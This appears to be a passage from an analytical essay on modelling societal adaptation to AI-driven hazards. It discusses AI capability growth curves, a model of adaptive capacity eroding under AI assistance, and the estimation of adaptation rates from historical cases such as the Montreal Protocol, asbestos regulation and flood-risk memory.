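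The height of the ceiling also matters. With a ceiling of 10, society would be overloaded from about year 6 until about year 18, when capacity would overtake the hazard again. The modeller would then have to decide whether the society could survive about twelve years of overload.

Some hazards, such as job losses, have an obvious ceiling. A modeller might also expect a hazard to level off because AI capability does, but there is disagreement about whether the data support this. Much of the disagreement concerns measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019.

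Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. They also proposed that capability is the product of several components, such as a language model's basic training and its later training in step-by-step reasoning, and that each component follows its own S-curve. The product keeps growing almost exponentially as long as a new component takes off before the last one flattens, and the growth ends when there are no more new components. They concluded that the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve.

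Later measurements have not shown the slowdown. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of models released up to May 2026 and did not challenge the exponential growth. In November, METR's own researchers reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that progress remained fast in skills relevant to AI research and was becoming harder to measure. A modeller who assumes capability will level off soon therefore needs a reason other than the trend.

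Even if growth continues, its long-run form is uncertain. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results, and all four matched the past about equally well. Their forecasts differed on when AI could do tasks that would take a person 125 years. The exponential curve reached that level in mid-2032 and a faster-than-exponential curve at the end of 2029, while a curve with a ceiling almost never reached it.

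The growth rate also depends on what is measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score. He cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Scanning software for known flaws resembles a benchmark task, so the faster trend may suit that hazard. Replacing a whole profession involves messier work, so the slower trend may be a better guide.

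### A collapse threshold derived from AI assistance

In the six forms, AI affects capacity only through the pressure it creates. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) studies a more direct effect, in which people who rely on AI for answers lose the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Battu calls this ability adaptive capacity and gives it a value z between 0 and 1. People maintain it through exploration, that is, by diagnosing problems, testing ideas and correcting mistakes themselves.

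In Battu's benchmark, the level of exploration s falls as the intensity of AI assistance rises from 0 to 1:

s = 0.85 − 0.6 × (AI intensity)

Adaptive capacity then changes according to

z′ = 4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z

The first term is the capacity that exploration rebuilds, and the second is the capacity that decays when work becomes routine. Capacity settles where the two are equal, which requires z(1 − z) = (1 − s)/(4s). The left side peaks at 0.25, when z = 0.5. The right side grows as exploration falls and reaches 0.25 when s = 0.5, which corresponds to an AI intensity of 0.583. At any higher intensity the equation has no solution, so capacity falls towards zero.

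There is limited warning before this threshold. Capacity settles at 0.95 with no AI assistance, at 0.71 when the intensity of assistance is 0.5, and at 0.5 when the intensity is 0.583. Workers could still perform well on familiar tasks throughout this decline, because the loss appears only when circumstances change and they have to find a new way of working.

Reducing the use of AI afterwards may not restore what was lost. If capacity z falls below a certain level, too little remains to rebuild from, and z keeps falling even if exploration returns to its original level. In the benchmark, capacity recovers from any level above about 0.05 if AI assistance stops completely, but it has to be above 0.29 to recover if AI intensity is only cut back to 0.5.

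The threshold comes from the z² in the rebuilding term, which means that a society with plenty of capacity rebuilds it much more efficiently than one with little. Battu justifies this by the need for mentors, established routines and prior knowledge. The argument is reasonable, but it does not show that the exponent should be 2. With z in place of z² and every other number unchanged, capacity no longer collapses. It settles at 0.25 even when AI intensity is at its maximum, and it recovers when the AI is withdrawn.

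Battu states that the increasing returns produce the threshold, and describes the paper's figures as illustrations and "not calibrated estimates". Battu also shows that the effect reverses if AI encourages exploration, for instance by offering competing hypotheses for the user to assess. To test the model, Battu proposes giving groups of workers different histories of AI assistance, bringing them all to the same final level, and then giving them unfamiliar problems. If only the current level of assistance affected their results, the model would not need a stock of adaptive capacity.

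*The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports a similar threshold in a simulation of human capability. Average human capability stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80, then falls to 0.16 when AI capability reaches 0.90 and to 0.045 at 0.95. The threshold appeared for every combination of parameters tested, and only its location changed. This is useful evidence about the parameters, but Battu's exponent shows that a threshold can persist across many parameter values and still disappear when one term takes a different form.

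Neither threshold is a break-even adaptation rate. Battu's model contains no hazard, so it can show that people lose the ability to adapt but not that society is overloaded as a result. The two ideas can be combined by assuming that protective capacity in the worked example grows at a rate of 0.42z. With no AI assistance, z is 0.95 and the adaptation rate is 0.40, just enough to keep up. If z has settled at 0.71 because AI intensity is 0.5, the adaptation rate is 0.30 and society is overloaded after 6.9 years. In this version, a moderate decline in adaptive capacity is enough to overload society, even though adaptive capacity never collapses.

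### Difference, ratio or threshold

A model also needs a measure of how far capacity falls short. Sienicki and Sienicki define the gap as capability minus control. A modeller could similarly use X − A, or could instead use the ratio X/A or record only whether X has passed A. These measures can lead to different conclusions about whether a society is becoming safer.

The society whose capacity grows at 0.35 a year is overloaded after 13.9 years. Its spare capacity, A − X, rises from 0.5 to 6.3 over more than eleven years, then falls to zero in less than three. The ratio rises steadily from the first day, while the threshold measure shows nothing until the overload. Sienicki and Sienicki's condition for a widening gap compares absolute speeds, and at the start capacity gains 0.35 units a year while pressure gains 0.2. By that condition, the society would appear to be improving for most of the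 time before the overload.

Differences also depend on the units chosen. Suppose an index of AI capability rises from 10 to 14 while an index of control rises from 5 to 8. The gap grows from 5 to 6. If every point on the control index is counted double, control rises from 10 to 16 and the gap falls from 0 to −2, although the facts are the same. Sienicki and Sienicki note that, in their own equation, the choice of scales affects both the size of the gap and its apparent rate of change, and that rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. Because the indices have no common scale, the paper treats the equation as conceptual notation.

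The ratio of capability to control falls by 12.5 percent under either version of the control index, so the units affect its level but not its direction. A modeller therefore needs a common scale to say that overload begins at a ratio of 1. Using ratios also means assuming that equal multiples represent equal changes in what is being measured. Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails for METR's time horizon. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

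Combining all hazards into one number can also hide a shortfall against one of them, whichever measure is used. If cyber defences can absorb 1.6 units and face 0.2, while biological defences can absorb 0.4 and face 0.8, total capacity is twice total pressure, but society still lacks adequate protection against biological attack. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend separate requirements for separate kinds of failure. A modeller who needs a single total has to explain how spare capacity in one area could help in another.

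A difference or a ratio also has to be turned into an outcome. Economists who study conflict have worked on this problem. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two formulas for the chance that one side wins a contest. Applied to the example, with harm as one side and society as the other, the chance that harm wins is either

X^m / (X^m + A^m) or 1 / (1 + e^(k(A − X)))

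The left formula depends on the ratio and the right formula depends on the difference. The parameters m and k set how much an advantage counts. As m grows, the ratio formula approaches a threshold rule, under which the stronger side always wins.

Hirshleifer argues that ratios suit battles on open ground, where both sides are well informed and can fight without tiring. Differences suit contests with places to hide, poor information and winners who become exhausted, because a side that puts up no resistance can still keep something. An automated attack on thousands of identical computers is closer to the first case, while a disinformation campaign is closer to the second, because some communities will never encounter it and others will ignore it.

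The choice of equation matters even when capacity keeps up with pressure. If capacity grows at 0.4 a year, it is always twice the pressure, and under a threshold model society is safe forever. Suppose instead that society faces one contest at the start of each year for ten years, with m and k both set to 1. Under the ratio formula, each contest has a one-in-three chance of causing harm, and society has a 2 percent chance of surviving all ten. Under the difference formula, the chance of harm falls as spare capacity grows, and society has a 24 percent chance of surviving. Raising m to 3 increases the chance of survival under the ratio formula from 2 percent to 31 percent.

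## Estimating adaptation rates from past institutional responses

Each equation for adaptation includes a rate, which was invented for the worked example. Better values can come from how societies responded to asbestos, leaded petrol, ozone-depleting chemicals, poisonous medicines and a pandemic, since official records give dates for many of the steps. To estimate model parameters from such a case, a modeller needs the date of the first credible warning, the date of the first binding rule, and at least two measurements of the harm at known times.

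### From dates to a rate

The time between the warning and the rule is a response lag. The rate comes from what happens to the harm. Suppose a society closes the same share of the remaining gap between danger and safety every year. If the gap starts at G₀ and the rate is a, the gap after t years is

G(t) = G₀e^(−at)

If the gap halves in T years, then e^(−aT) = 1/2, so a = ln 2/T. For example, a gap that halves in 13 years closes at about 5 percent a year. More generally, if a fraction f of the gap remains after T years, the rate is ln(1/f)/T.

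Thirteen years also passed between the first warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the treaty that restricted them. Scientists published the warning in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (Salawitch, McBride and colleagues, 2023) reports that global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals peaked in 1987, so none of the gap closed in those 13 years. Putting this lag into the formula would therefore give a misleading adaptation rate of 5 percent.

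Combining the lag and the rate into one number also distorts the path of adaptation. By 2000, countries used 80 percent less of these chemicals than in 1986. Spread over the 26 years from the warning to 2000, that is a rate of 6 percent a year, and a model with this rate would show more than half of the gap already closed in 1987. A model with a 13-year lag followed by a rate of 11 or 12 percent a year would roughly match usage in both 1987 and 2000.

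The result must be corrected for growth in the hazard before it can serve as the growth rate of protective capacity. If harm is proportional to hazard pressure divided by capacity, it falls at the rate a − g, where a is the growth rate of capacity and g is that of the hazard. If harm falls by 5 percent a year while the hazard grows by 20 percent, capacity must be growing by 25 percent. Ignoring the hazard's growth would underestimate the adaptation rate by a factor of five.

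### Slow and fast responses

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is a convenient starting point because it was designed to collect much of what a modeller needs. For each of its 14 case studies, the agency asked contributors to report when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators did and when, and what costs and benefits followed. The table combines dates from that report with dates for other well-known cases.

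| Case | First credible warning | First binding national or global rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1925 | 1973, limits on lead content | 48 years |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931, dust controls | 33 years |
| Tobacco, United States | 1950 | 1965, warning labels | 15 years |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals, worldwide | 1974 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 years |
| Untested medicines, United States | October 1937 | June 1938, safety tests before sale | 8 months |
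| COVID-19, Italy | December 2019 | March 2020, national lockdown | 10 weeks |

The longest lag is more than 200 times the shortest, so these cases have no typical response speed that a model could use. A modeller has to argue that a particular AI hazard resembles some of the cases more than others.

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust injured people who breathed it. Britain decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later. At about that time, the European Environment Agency put British deaths from asbestos at about 3,000 a year and expected 250,000 to 400,000 more asbestos cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years. These cancers appear decades after exposure, so even a perfectly enforced ban leaves the death toll high for a generation. The lag between Deane's report and regulation is 100 years if measured to the ban, or 33 if measured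 to an earlier rule, but the adaptation rate cannot be estimated from the deaths recorded by 2001.

The dates for leaded petrol and tobacco also give only the lag between early warnings and the first rule. American health officials debated the dangers of leaded petrol at a national conference in 1925, and the federal government first limited its lead content in 1973. Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and in 1965 Congress required a warning on cigarette packets. The label did not restrict smoking, so the date of the first rule is weak evidence of when protection improved. To estimate a rate, a modeller would need repeated measurements, such as lead levels in blood or the share of adults who smoke.

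*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the poisoning that preceded the American drug law of 1938. In September 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, without testing it for toxicity. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison. Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths on 11 October, and the drug killed more than 100 people, many of them children. President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938 (FDA, *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*).

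Before that law passed, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to search for the product. With help from local officials, they recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons that the company had distributed. They happened to have the legal power to do so because the company had called the product an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none. Ballentine writes that the FDA could not have forced a recall if the label had read "solution". In a model, the recall is part of the level of protective capacity in 1937, and only the new law counts as growth in that capacity.

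Societies responded even faster to COVID-19. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases to the World Health Organization on 31 December 2019, Italy locked down on 9 March 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December. It is hard to estimate an adaptation rate from the infections that followed, because they rose and fell in waves that also depended on the season, immunity and new variants. The choice of start and end dates could therefore make the response look like a success or a failure.

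### Several rates from one treaty

Ozone-depleting chemicals offer the best data, because scientists have followed them from the factory to the stratosphere. Our World in Data's *Ozone Layer* tracks how much countries consume. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) estimates emissions of CFCs and their main substitutes, weighted by their effect on the climate. NOAA's *Has the Montreal Protocol been successful in reducing ozone-depleting substances* gives the combined level of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere at middle latitudes. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports how far that level over the Antarctic exceeds what it was before the ozone hole appeared.

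| Measure | Period | Change | Rate of fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 1986–2000 | Down 80% | 11.5% |
| Emissions | Late 1980s–2000 | Down by two-thirds | About 9% |
| Stratospheric level, middle latitudes | 1999–2022 | Down 18% | 0.9% |
| Antarctic excess | About 2000–2025 | Down by a third | 1.6% |

The same treaty therefore supports an adaptation rate of either 11.5 percent or 0.9 percent. Most of the difference comes from chemistry and old equipment. CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere for about 100 years, and old refrigerators and insulating foam still leak it. Methyl chloroform, which lasts only about five years, has fallen by 99 percent from its peak.

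Modellers should use consumption data to estimate how fast governments and companies act, and stratospheric measurements to estimate when people are safe. They face the same choice with AI hazards, because a ban on releasing a dangerous AI model could take effect in a day but would not delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

Consumption did not fall at a steady rate either. It fell by at least 10 percent a year between 1986 and 1995. Salawitch and colleagues put the total reduction at 98 percent by 2008, which implies a fall of about 29 percent a year after 2000. Governments tightened the treaty through amendments or adjustments from 1990 to 2007, so the decline reflects a series of rules, not only the 1987 one. Because consumption jumped by 28 percent in 1987, starting the calculation in that year raises the rate of decline up to 2000 from 11.5 to 14 percent a year.

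The formula behind the Antarctic figure assumes that the gap shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so it never closes completely. At 1.6 percent a year, a quarter of the excess would remain in the mid-2080s, when NOAA expects polar levels to have returned to those of 1980. A straight line through the same data would reach zero in about 2075. Both curves fit the first 25 years equally well because there are only two data points.

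Individual years can give a misleading picture of adaptation. The 2025 ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). An unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds around the pole, helped the 2026 hole grow. An estimate based on only those two years would show adaptation reversing, although ozone-depleting chemicals were still declining.

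### Long stability and sudden jumps

Even a well-measured adaptation rate is an average, and governments seldom move at their average speed. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) examined changes in public spending in many Western democracies. Most changes were small, but their sizes followed a power function, so the few very large changes were much more common than a bell curve would predict. The pattern held in both parliamentary and presidential systems. Local budgets jumped less than others, and in most systems increases were more uneven than cuts.

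Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) attribute such patterns to friction. Turning a problem into a decision takes effort, for example to win votes or form a coalition, and small adjustments are often not worth it. They argue that friction produces long periods of stability broken by dramatic change, rather than permanent gridlock. They compared 15 American data sets, covering budgets, other stages of policymaking, elections and stock prices. All had high kurtosis, meaning that tiny and extreme changes were both more common than in a bell curve. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) compared several countries and found that kurtosis was higher in institutions where decisions took more effort.

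Researchers still dispute the statistics. In a later paper with Fatke and Breunig, summarised in PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead*, Jones cautions that a popular type of graph can suggest a power function where there may be none. Workman and Thomas (2024) report a debate over whether L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis suited to small samples, captures what the theory means by a sudden change. A modeller does not need to settle the exact curve, because the uneven pace alone is enough to change a model's result.

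Suppose hazard pressure starts at half of protective capacity and grows at 5 percent a year. If capacity also grows at 5 percent a year, society is never overloaded. If capacity instead stands still for 20 years at a time and then jumps to 2.7 times its old level, its average growth is the same, but pressure overtakes it after about 14 years. Society is then overloaded for the last 6 years of every 20-year cycle.

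If the jumps come at random, once every 20 years on average, there is a 50 percent chance that none arrives in the first 14 years. The constant-rate model predicts certain survival, while the random-jump model gives at least a 50 percent chance of overload. Both models have the same average adaptation rate, so better data on that average would not help us choose between them.

Jumps also make the rate harder to estimate. In this example, the true long-run rate is 5 percent, but a researcher who studied ten years without a jump would report zero, and one whose ten years included a jump would report 10 percent.

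Budget data cannot provide every number needed for a model with jumps. They measure spending rather than protection, and the distribution of budget changes by size does not show whether large increases come when a hazard is greatest. Some of the extreme changes are cuts, so a realistic model should let capacity fall suddenly as well as rise. If disasters trigger the increases, as the 1938 law suggests, a model should link the jumps to harm rather than to the passage of time.

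### How the estimates mislead

The start of a lag is often a matter of judgement. The drug law took about eight months, counted from the deaths in Tulsa. But according to the FDA's *Milestones US Food and Drug Law History*, the Senate received the first bill to replace the old law in 1933 and the legislative battle lasted five years, so counting from that bill makes the lag seven times as long. Both dates are defensible, because the shorter lag measures how fast Congress acted once a disaster had broken the deadlock, while the longer one includes the deadlock.

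London's cholera outbreak of 1854 shows the same problem on a smaller scale. On 7 September the physician John Snow recommended disabling a contaminated water pump in Broad Street, and the authorities removed its handle the next day. Snow had published his theory that dirty water spread cholera five years earlier, so the lag was one day if measured from his recommendation, or five years if measured from his theory. According to the European Environment Agency, the outbreak was already declining when the handle came off, so crediting the whole fall in deaths to its removal would exaggerate the effect.

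The estimated delay can depend as much on which rule counts as the response as on which warning starts the clock. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol cans in 1977, three years after the 1974 warning and ten years before the Montreal Protocol. A modeller would use three years for the fastest national response and thirteen for global coordination.

A rule may also fail to change behaviour. The Montreal Protocol ended almost all permitted production of CFCs in 2010. Yet NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reports that emissions of CFC-11 were 25 percent higher in 2014–2016 than their 2002–2012 average. Investigators traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. After scientists announced the discovery in 2018, emissions fell by 26 percent in a year. Scientists could detect the violation because they can measure CFC-11 in air samples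 without relying on producers' reports. If the only evidence comes from the organisations bound by a rule, an estimate of the adaptation rate may include compliance that never happened.

Case collections add bias through their choice of cases and possibly their choice of contributors. The European Environment Agency chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. All 14 were "false negatives", hazards that authorities had considered harmless until evidence of damage emerged. The agency also looked for false alarms, in which governments had taken precautions that proved unnecessary, and invited industry representatives to submit some, but it found no example it considered suitable. Many contributors had taken part in the events they described. For example, Joe Farman, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on ozone-depleting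 chemicals. The agency disclosed this involvement. Such contributors know the record well, but they may also remember the delays most vividly.

These cases were selected to learn from mistakes, so a hazard that regulators contained at once had little chance of inclusion. The agency's second volume, in 2013, added tobacco and lead. PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk information service, notes that five of that volume's stories show the benefits of responding quickly to early warnings. Still, neither volume's cases are a random sample of the hazards societies have faced, so the average lag in either is not an estimate of the typical lag.

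Survivorship bias has the opposite effect and makes adaptation look faster than it was. Suppose ten societies face the same deadly hazard. Five adapt at 2 percent a year and collapse, and five adapt at 8 percent and survive. A historian with only the survivors' records would report an adaptation rate of 8 percent, although the average was 5. Every regulator's archive comes from a society that lasted long enough to keep it. The problem is worse for a global hazard such as ozone depletion, because we can observe only one world, and in that world governments reached an agreement. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

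Finally, most of the rules in the table restrict the hazard itself, which Bernardi and colleagues do not count as adaptation. The Montreal Protocol removed the chemicals, and it succeeded partly because industry developed substitutes. Using its 11.5 percent as the growth rate of protective capacity assumes that institutions can build defences against AI as quickly as they phased out a replaceable product.

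### The argument from COVID-19

The essay *Always Account for Adaptation* argues that forecasters tend to expect too little adaptation. Its writer remembers stocking up on beans in a Helsinki supermarket in early March 2020, when the shelves were full and hardly anyone seemed worried. The writer expected COVID-19 to sweep through passive societies and overwhelm their hospitals. A week later the bean shelf was empty. Most governments responded, many of them aggressively, and hospitals mostly coped. The essay attributes the writer's mistake to imagining a society that would not react to a new threat.

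The essay applies the lesson to AI. Most organisations have poor computer security, but most have suffered little from it, so they have had no reason to spend more. If AI makes attacks common, organisations can improve their security a great deal at low cost. Similarly, people who learn that AI can fake any video will stop trusting videos from unknown sources. Much of the damage would then come from the adaptation itself, such as the loss of amateur footage as evidence.

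This supports letting the adaptation rate in a model rise with hazard pressure. A rate measured in January and February 2020 would have been close to zero in most of Europe, and a forecast that held it constant would have failed within weeks. The computer security argument gives weaker support for lasting adaptation, because an organisation can turn on multi-factor authentication only once, which raises its protective capacity but not the rate at which that capacity grows.

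The essay concedes that the pandemic response was late, clumsy and expensive, and that some people think it did more damage than it prevented. A model that includes fast adaptation should therefore also include the money it takes and the harm it may do. COVID-19 is also a single case, so it cannot show how fast societies usually adapt.

The pandemic favoured a quick response because infected people fell ill within days, officials published deaths daily, and people could protect themselves by staying at home. With asbestos, decades passed between exposure and disease. A wave of AI-enabled fraud would resemble the pandemic, since victims notice missing money. A gradual loss of human skills or political influence would be closer to asbestos. One reader of the essay objected that many people have not noticed how convincing AI-generated text and video have become, and so cannot guard against them.

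The essay's main exception is a world in which AI capabilities are secret, concentrated in few hands and very sudden. According to the essay, each of these conditions is hard to sustain, but they tend to occur together. The likelihood of the exception depends on how strongly they are linked. If each condition had a 20 percent chance, the chance of all three would be 0.8 percent if they were independent and 20 percent if they always occurred together.

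## Whether repeated shocks speed up adaptation

COVID-19 was a single shock, but a model of accumulating AI harms needs an assumption about how societies respond to the fifth or tenth. If societies learn to cope better with each shock, the adaptation rate rises. If each shock uses up money, staff and trust, protective capacity shrinks, and a later shock of the same size does more damage. Researchers have found signs of both effects in disaster records and in the remains of early societies.

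### Falling losses from weather disasters

*Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* (Formetta and Feyen, 2019) provides the broadest evidence of improvement. Formetta and Feyen analysed 16,412 floods, storms, droughts, heatwaves and cold spells that the reinsurer Munich Re recorded between 1980 and 2016. They drew a circle around each event, then divided deaths by the number of people exposed inside it and economic losses by the exposed area's economic output. Between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016, the average death rate fell about 6.5-fold and the loss rate nearly 5-fold.

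The midpoints of those periods are 27 years apart, so on average the death rate fell by about 7 percent a year (ln 6.5/27) and the loss rate by about 6 percent. But most of the fall came early, and the curve then flattened. A modeller who treated 7 percent as a permanent rate would predict another 6.5-fold fall over the next 27 years, which is unlikely given the flattening.

The fall does not show that disasters caused the improvement. Death and loss rates were lower in richer countries, and a growing economy can pay for flood defences and warning systems even without a recent flood. The number of recorded events also rose by about 17 a year. If the newer records include more small disasters that kill few people, the typical death rate would fall without any adaptation.

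The period a study covers also affects its result. Tanoue, Hirabayashi and Ikeuchi (2016), in *Global-scale river flood vulnerability in the last 50 years*, found that economic losses relative to exposure rose and then fell in all but the richest countries, with no significant overall trend. A study that began near the peak would record only the fall.

### When the second disaster is larger than the first

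Comparing two disasters in the same place gives a more direct test of learning. Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022), in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, collected 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts, with the two events in each pair on average 16 years apart. For each pair, experts scored changes in the damage, the severity of the event, the number of people and assets exposed, and their vulnerability, meaning how easily they came to harm. Scores ran from −2 (large decrease) to +2 (large increase).

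Vulnerability fell in 80 percent of the pairs. After a flood in Jakarta in 2007, for example, Indonesia set up a national disaster agency and trained residents to respond. A slightly smaller flood in 2013 killed 38 people, compared with 79 in 2007.

Results were much worse when the second event was more severe. Among the 18 such pairs, damage rose in 11 and fell in only two. In seven of the 18, the second event was so much larger that local people had probably never experienced anything like it. Damage rose in six of those and fell in none. In the Swedish city of Malmö, a cloudburst in 2014 overwhelmed the sewers and caused €66 million of damage, compared with €6 million in a smaller flood a few years earlier. Cape Town added a dam to its water supply after a two-year drought, but a later four-year drought nearly emptied its reserves.

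Kreibich and colleagues suggest two reasons why past shocks may not prepare a society for larger ones. Levees and reservoirs become ineffective beyond their design limit, and authorities usually prepare after a disaster, with that disaster in mind. A modeller can represent this by setting protective capacity to the largest past shock plus a safety margin. In this model, a society with a 20 percent margin copes indefinitely if each shock is 10 percent larger than the last, but is overloaded every time if each is 50 percent larger, however many shocks it has been through.

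The two successes were expensive. Germany and Austria spent about €3.6 billion on flood protection between the Danube floods of 2002 and 2013, and the second flood cost €1.7 billion less than the first. The spending may still have been worthwhile, because the 2013 flood was larger and would have done more damage without the new defences, which remain in place. Barcelona spent about €136 million on structural measures and cut its damage from €33.6 million to €3.5 million. In both cases the second event was only moderately more severe than the first, so neither is an example of coping with an unprecedented event.

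The study has no comparison group of places that escaped the first disaster. If economic vulnerability fell everywhere by 6 percent a year, as Formetta and Feyen's figures imply, it would fall by about 60 percent in 16 years even in places without a disaster. The 80 percent figure therefore can't be used to distinguish learning from the general trend. The evidence is weaker for droughts than for floods, because changes in vulnerability to drought did not correlate significantly with changes in damage. The finding about unprecedented events rests on only seven pairs, but the general trend cannot explain it, since damage rose despite that trend.

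### How flood models represent memory

Damage on the Meuse was much lower in 1995 than in 1993, although the two floods were of similar size. New Orleans had the opposite experience, as higher levees replaced frequent small floods with rare catastrophic ones. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, built a model that can produce both patterns. Its central variable is awareness of flood risk, M, which changes according to

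dM/dt = Δ(t) × S − μM

If the community does not raise its levees after a flood, the shock of that flood, S, equals the share of the settlement destroyed. Δ(t) is zero except at the moment of a flood, when it adds all of S to awareness. Awareness fades at a proportional rate μ, the memory loss rate. Between floods it follows M₀e^(−μt), where M₀ is its level just after the last flood, so it halves every ln 2/μ years.

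*Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology*, by Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, uses a memory loss rate of 0.06 a year in a later version of the model and tests others from 0.015 to 0.24. The table shows how much awareness is left just before the next flood if floods arrive at regular intervals and each adds 0.1.

| Memory loss rate per year | Years for awareness to halve | Awareness left, floods every 10 years | Awareness left, floods every 50 years |
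|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 46 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 0.06 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 0.24 | 3 | 0.01 | Almost 0 |

When awareness fades at a rate of 0.06, making floods five times rarer reduces the remaining awareness more than twentyfold, and people move back towards the river. In the later version of the model, population density moves towards 1/(1 + 5M) of its maximum, where M is awareness. That is 62 percent when M is 0.12 and 97 percent when M is 0.005. A levee that stops small floods therefore leaves more people exposed to a flood large enough to overtop it.

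Levees also weaken awareness in another way in the 2013 model. If a community raises its levees after a flood, people may feel safer and the shock S may be smaller. Protective capacity and awareness can therefore move in opposite directions, and a modeller who used one variable for both would miss this effect.

The assumption that only floods create awareness has some support. Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite a survey of 400 people in flood-prone areas, in which 90 percent named past floods as the main source of their awareness and 5 percent mentioned official information. But the model describes imaginary communities, and its memory loss rate comes from the researchers' own earlier work. Policy might also change that rate. PreventionWeb's *Exploring the role of risk perception in influencing flood losses over time* summarises a simulation in which losses fell substantially in societies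 that worked to raise awareness.

People can also remember a danger without staying prepared for it. *Estimating parameter values of a socio-hydrological flood model* (Barendrecht, 2018) uses separate rates for forgetfulness and the decay of precautionary measures. For example, hospital staff may remember a cyberattack vividly and still stop testing their backups.

A modeller could set the adaptation rate to a₀ + bM, where a₀ is the rate without recent shocks and b is the strength of learning. Capacity would then keep growing faster for a while after a shock has passed, unlike in an equation that reacts only to current pressure. The extra growth fades unless another shock renews it.

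### Recovery in prehistoric populations

Archaeological records cover a far longer period than modern disaster records. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) studied 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough measure of how many people were active in a region, and counted a downturn whenever this measure fell significantly below an expected growth curve.

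They measured two properties of each downturn. If activity starts at b, falls to a minimum of x and ends at e, then in the usual case where e lies between x and b:

Resistance = 1 − 2(b − x)/(b + (b − x))

Resilience = 2(b − x)/((b − x) + (b − e)) − 1

A population whose activity fell from 100 to 60 and returned to 90 would have a resistance of 0.43 and a resilience of 0.6. A resistance of 1 means activity did not fall, and a resilience of 1 means it recovered fully.

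Resistance and resilience scores were both higher where downturns were more frequent. Frequency accounted for 46 percent of the variation in resistance and 29 percent of the variation in resilience. Farming and herding societies had more downturns than several other groups, so taking up farming or herding may have made people both more vulnerable and better at recovering. Riris and colleagues speculate that downturns encouraged people to pass on useful knowledge and strengthen ties between communities.

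The measure of frequency weakens this conclusion. Each downturn's frequency is the number of downturns the region had had so far, divided by the length of that downturn. A region's tenth downturn scores 200 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years, and 50 if it lasts 200 years. Shorter downturns therefore get higher frequencies, and they may also be shallower because activity had less time to fall, so some of the correlation could appear even if nobody learned anything. A stronger test would use the number of earlier downturns alone.

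The sample also leaves out regions with no downturns, which may include populations that resisted shocks well without much practice. Survivorship bias may also have raised average recovery without any learning, because fragile communities disappeared. This kind of selection would do little to help a single global society, because there would be no sturdier society to replace it.

### States that grow fragile with age

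Some historical evidence suggests that repeated shocks exhaust societies. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a 2023 study led by Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University, applied the statistics of human lifespans to 324 premodern states. It found that the risk of a state ending rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off. Co-author Luke Kemp writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that a second database of 291 societies gave a similar result, and that the pattern remained after the researchers excluded dynasties. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that the risk stayed constant as empires aged.

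This claim is about how the hazard rate, a state's yearly risk of ending, changes with the state's age. Suppose the risk rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 percent a year over 200 years and then stays there. The state's chance of surviving the first two centuries is 37 percent, the same as with a constant risk of 0.5 percent. If it survives those, its chance of surviving the next two is 20 percent, compared with 37 percent under the constant risk. The two models might be hard to tell apart using records of young states, even though their predictions for old states are very different.

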